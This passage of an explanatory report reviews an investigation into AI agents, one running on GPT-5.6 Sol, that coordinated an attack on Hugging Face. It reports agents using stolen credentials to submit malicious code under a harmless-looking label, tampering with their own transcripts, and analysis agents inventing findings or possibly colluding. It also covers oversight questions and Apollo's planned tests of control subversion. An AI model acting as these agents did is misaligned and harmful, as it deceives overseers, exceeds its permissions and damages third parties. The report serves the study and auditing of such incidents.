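| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

The biggest weakness was the analysis. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They did not notice it lying to them, but they could not rule that out.

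They did notice other errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that the AI agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

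Some of the numbers also depended on how the investigators instructed the AI. The investigators reported that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of cheating.

The investigators checked some of this work by hand, but the report gives no overall error rate for the AI analysis. They could have estimated one by inserting 50 invented incidents into the transcripts and counting how many the analysis agents found. They could also have asked a model from another company to repeat part of the work. In March, METR had advised Anthropic to use several different models for important reviews because a single model might miss something or collude.

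OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, although the private version contained more than 100. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. The investigators admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and editing, but they stood by their main conclusions.

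The investigation is good evidence that the agents communicated and attacked Hugging Face together, because the messages themselves survive and the investigators could trace most of them to their authors. It is weaker evidence about why the agents did it, because those findings rely more on the AI's summaries.

It also cannot be used to score OpenAI's own reviewers, because the seven questions that the investigators and OpenAI agreed on were all about the agents, their instructions and the test they were taking. None covered whether the safeguards were adequate or whether staff should have restarted the evaluations after the crash on 4 July.

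### Comparing predictions with what happened

No published study seems to score AI safety reviewers' predictions against later incidents. METR assessed the risk of rogue AI agents inside OpenAI and three other companies in February and March 2026, only months before the breach, so a comparison would be possible. After the breach, one of the August investigators wrote an essay for Planned Obsolescence about what had been surprising. But people often misremember what they expected, so an overseer would need predictions that reviewers wrote down beforehand, preferably with probabilities.

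The closest comparison is about the speed of AI research, not accidents. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems.) In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The two figures measure slightly different things. But if the pace doubled and AI caused just over half of the increase, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5, more than Greenblatt expected.

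This estimate lends support to one of METR's earlier criticisms. In May, METR objected that Anthropic had considered only whether AI could fully automate research, not whether it might greatly accelerate research before then. By November, METR believed AI was greatly accelerating research, even though AI still could not make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

However, METR supplied both the criticism and the supporting evidence, which outsiders cannot fully check. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, and METR's team disagreed about some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic redacted much of the result. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details could help other developers go faster,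 according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The new assessments inside OpenAI are a chance to keep better records. According to thezvi, Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Before starting, Apollo's six assessors could each write down the probability that each claim will hold up over the four-month assessment, and give the figures to someone outside both organisations. That would produce only 24 forecasts on four related questions, too few to rank the assessors. If METR, Transluce and Goodfire did the same for every assessment, an overseer could have enough forecasts to start comparing them within a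 few years.
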